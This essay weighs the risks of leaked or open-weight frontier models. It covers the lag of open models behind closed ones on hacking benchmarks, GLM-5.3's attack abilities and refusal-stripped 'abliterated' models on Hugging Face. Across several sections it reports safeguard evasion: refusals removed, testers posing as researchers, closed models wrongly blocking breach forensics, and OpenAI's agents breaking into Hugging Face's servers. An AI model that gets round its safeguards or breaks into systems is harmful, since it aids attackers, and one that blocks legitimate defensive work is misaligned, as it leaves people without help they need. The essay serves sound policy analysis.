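Developers have been unsure for some time whether their more capable models are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This cautious wording does not mean that anybody came close to a weapon. Anthropic found the accounts, banned them and reported them, but it would have had no accounts to find if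 the same people had been using a leaked copy.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A leak matters less if people can soon download an equally good model anyway. The usual measure of how soon is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight one that performs about as well.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that take a decade of experience. It also tests the models on simulated networks. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

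The US government has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.3's predecessor with closed models on hacking and on a wider set of skills. CAISI (2026) had done the same for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that spring.

| Open-weight model | Tested by | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
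| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Long simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All skills combined | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All skills combined | 6 months |

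AISI concludes from its results that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those of January to September 2025. The open models were cheaper. A full run at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them. They may be the more relevant test for judging a leak, since a real break-in takes many steps in a row. However, the simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

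It would not say whether open models would keep up after April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Early signs suggested they wouldn't. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, was significantly below the newest closed models.

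### GLM-5.3

Then on 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it.

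Z.ai published the weights at the end of the month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their best hacking models. Two weeks gives partners time to find some flaws, but few companies could install all the fixes that quickly, and Z.ai could not take the model back once the weights were public.

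Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of tests built around flaws in Google's Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain that difference. On the benchmark where Mythos Preview had succeeded on six tasks out of 100, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four.

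Anthropic ran these tests and sells a competing product, so it had reasons to make an open-weight rival look dangerous. But others broadly agree about the model's abilities. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, described in the same article, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models of April, but newer closed models were already ahead of it.

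The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Narayanan and Kapoor proposed the same test for LLaMA, and it has the same weaknesses here. It also covers less than six weeks, whereas they allowed a few months. The absence of such reports rules out an immediate catastrophe, which some people may have feared, but little else.

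### Altered models on Hugging Face

Few people need to remove a model's safety training themselves, because others publish copies that no longer refuse, which users call "abliterated". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted more than 6,000 of them on Hugging Face in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, used a broader search that autumn and found more than 29,000 pages advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. The figures count uploads, many of them probably versions of the same few models, and don't measure how many people use the models or for what.

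Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the site handles such models in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer. In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that was labeled in its title as being for offensive hacking. In November, the same user still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, and other people's models were still advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the others.

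The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Even Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make the technique possible, said he felt torn. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but thought that distributing altered models to everybody was different. He has a point, because Meta's takedown notices made LLaMA less convenient to find, while a site that hosts altered models helps people get them.

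Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that every abliterated model, meaning one altered to remove its refusals, failed. The smallest Llama 3.1 scored 97 out of 100 for safety before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. Altered versions of popular models typically appeared within three days of the original's release.

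Some of the findings fit less well with the view that open weights are the problem. Unaltered open models scored about as well as closed ones. An open model also helped testers seven to eight times as often when they said they were researchers as when they said they were terrorists, so terrorists could avoid many refusals by lying about who they are. The organisation looked for signs that extremists were using these models and found only one chatbot. Finding so little is more reassuring than it would usually be, because its staff spend their time looking for such use. The organisation adds that its score measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether that person could act on it, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed at that step.

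### What open weights give defenders

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models strengthen defence, increase transparency and let more people find and fix flaws. CBS News reports that Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

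The companies soon had a good example. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that July, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the intruders had done. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable, both closed models, misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that this is why people should not treat "abliterated" as meaning "harmful".

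The case is convincing evidence that safeguards can be too cautious. It is weaker evidence that every capable model should be open, since a closed developer could also solve the problem by giving known defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval, and many victims would never get approved.

None of this supports the claim that a leak would do little harm. Published weights reach both attackers and defenders, while leaked weights mostly reach people willing to break a licence, as Meserole complained about LLaMA. A large company's security team won't be among them.

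A column in Lawfare, a site about national security law, is the most pessimistic about control. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening their own and companies' computer security. Governments should surely do that, but the advice assumes they have time, and restrictions on the best models are one of the few things that give them some.

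### If a 2026 frontier model leaked

If someone had released the weights of Mythos Preview as a torrent on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, the public would have had a model of that kind about 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. That lead would have been almost the same as in the LLaMA leak, which came 137 days before Meta published Llama 2.

People could have done very different things with a more capable model in those months. Hobbyists spent LLaMA's 137 days getting it to run on laptops and hold a conversation. In the months after April 2026, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone with a leaked copy of Mythos Preview could have looked for the same vulnerabilities at the same time.

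A simple model shows what the head start is worth. Suppose there are *N* flaws that both sides can find, that defenders fix *r* of them a month, and that attackers get the model *T* months after defenders do. If we add up the flaws still open in each month once attackers can use them, the total exposure, in flaw-months, is:

(*N* − *rT*)² / 2*r*

With 10,000 flaws and 2,000 fixes a month, a leak on the first day results in 25,000 flaw-months of exposure. Giving defenders a four-month head start cuts this by 96%, to 1,000. If defenders fix only 500 flaws a month, the head start cuts exposure by 36%, from 100,000 flaw-months to 64,000. Real attackers would not find every flaw at once, and some flaws matter far more than others. But the calculation suggests that keeping a model secure for a few months helps a great deal when companies install fixes quickly, and much less when they don't.

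The lags that AISI and CAISI measured suggest that an open-weight equivalent of a model released now would arrive in about four to eight months. That estimate extrapolates from a handful of models, and a leak might shorten the lag. Other developers could study the leaked weights, or train their own models on unlimited answers from the leaked model, which is much easier than copying a model through an API.

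If a frontier model's leaked weights took up a terabyte, running them would take at least 13 chips of the kind Meta trained LLaMA on, or about $26 an hour at 2023 rental prices. Few hobbyists would do that, but a criminal gang could easily afford to. LLaMA's record mostly covers hobbyists, so it is least informative about the people most likely to use a leaked frontier model.

A head start of a few months would probably help less in biology than in software security. A software company can fix a flaw and send customers the update within weeks, whereas vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build. If a leaked model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a delay of four to eight months would leave the public only slightly better prepared when an open model with the same ability arrived. The delay would still prevent any harm the leak would have caused in those months, but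 whether a developer then chose to publish such a model would matter more.
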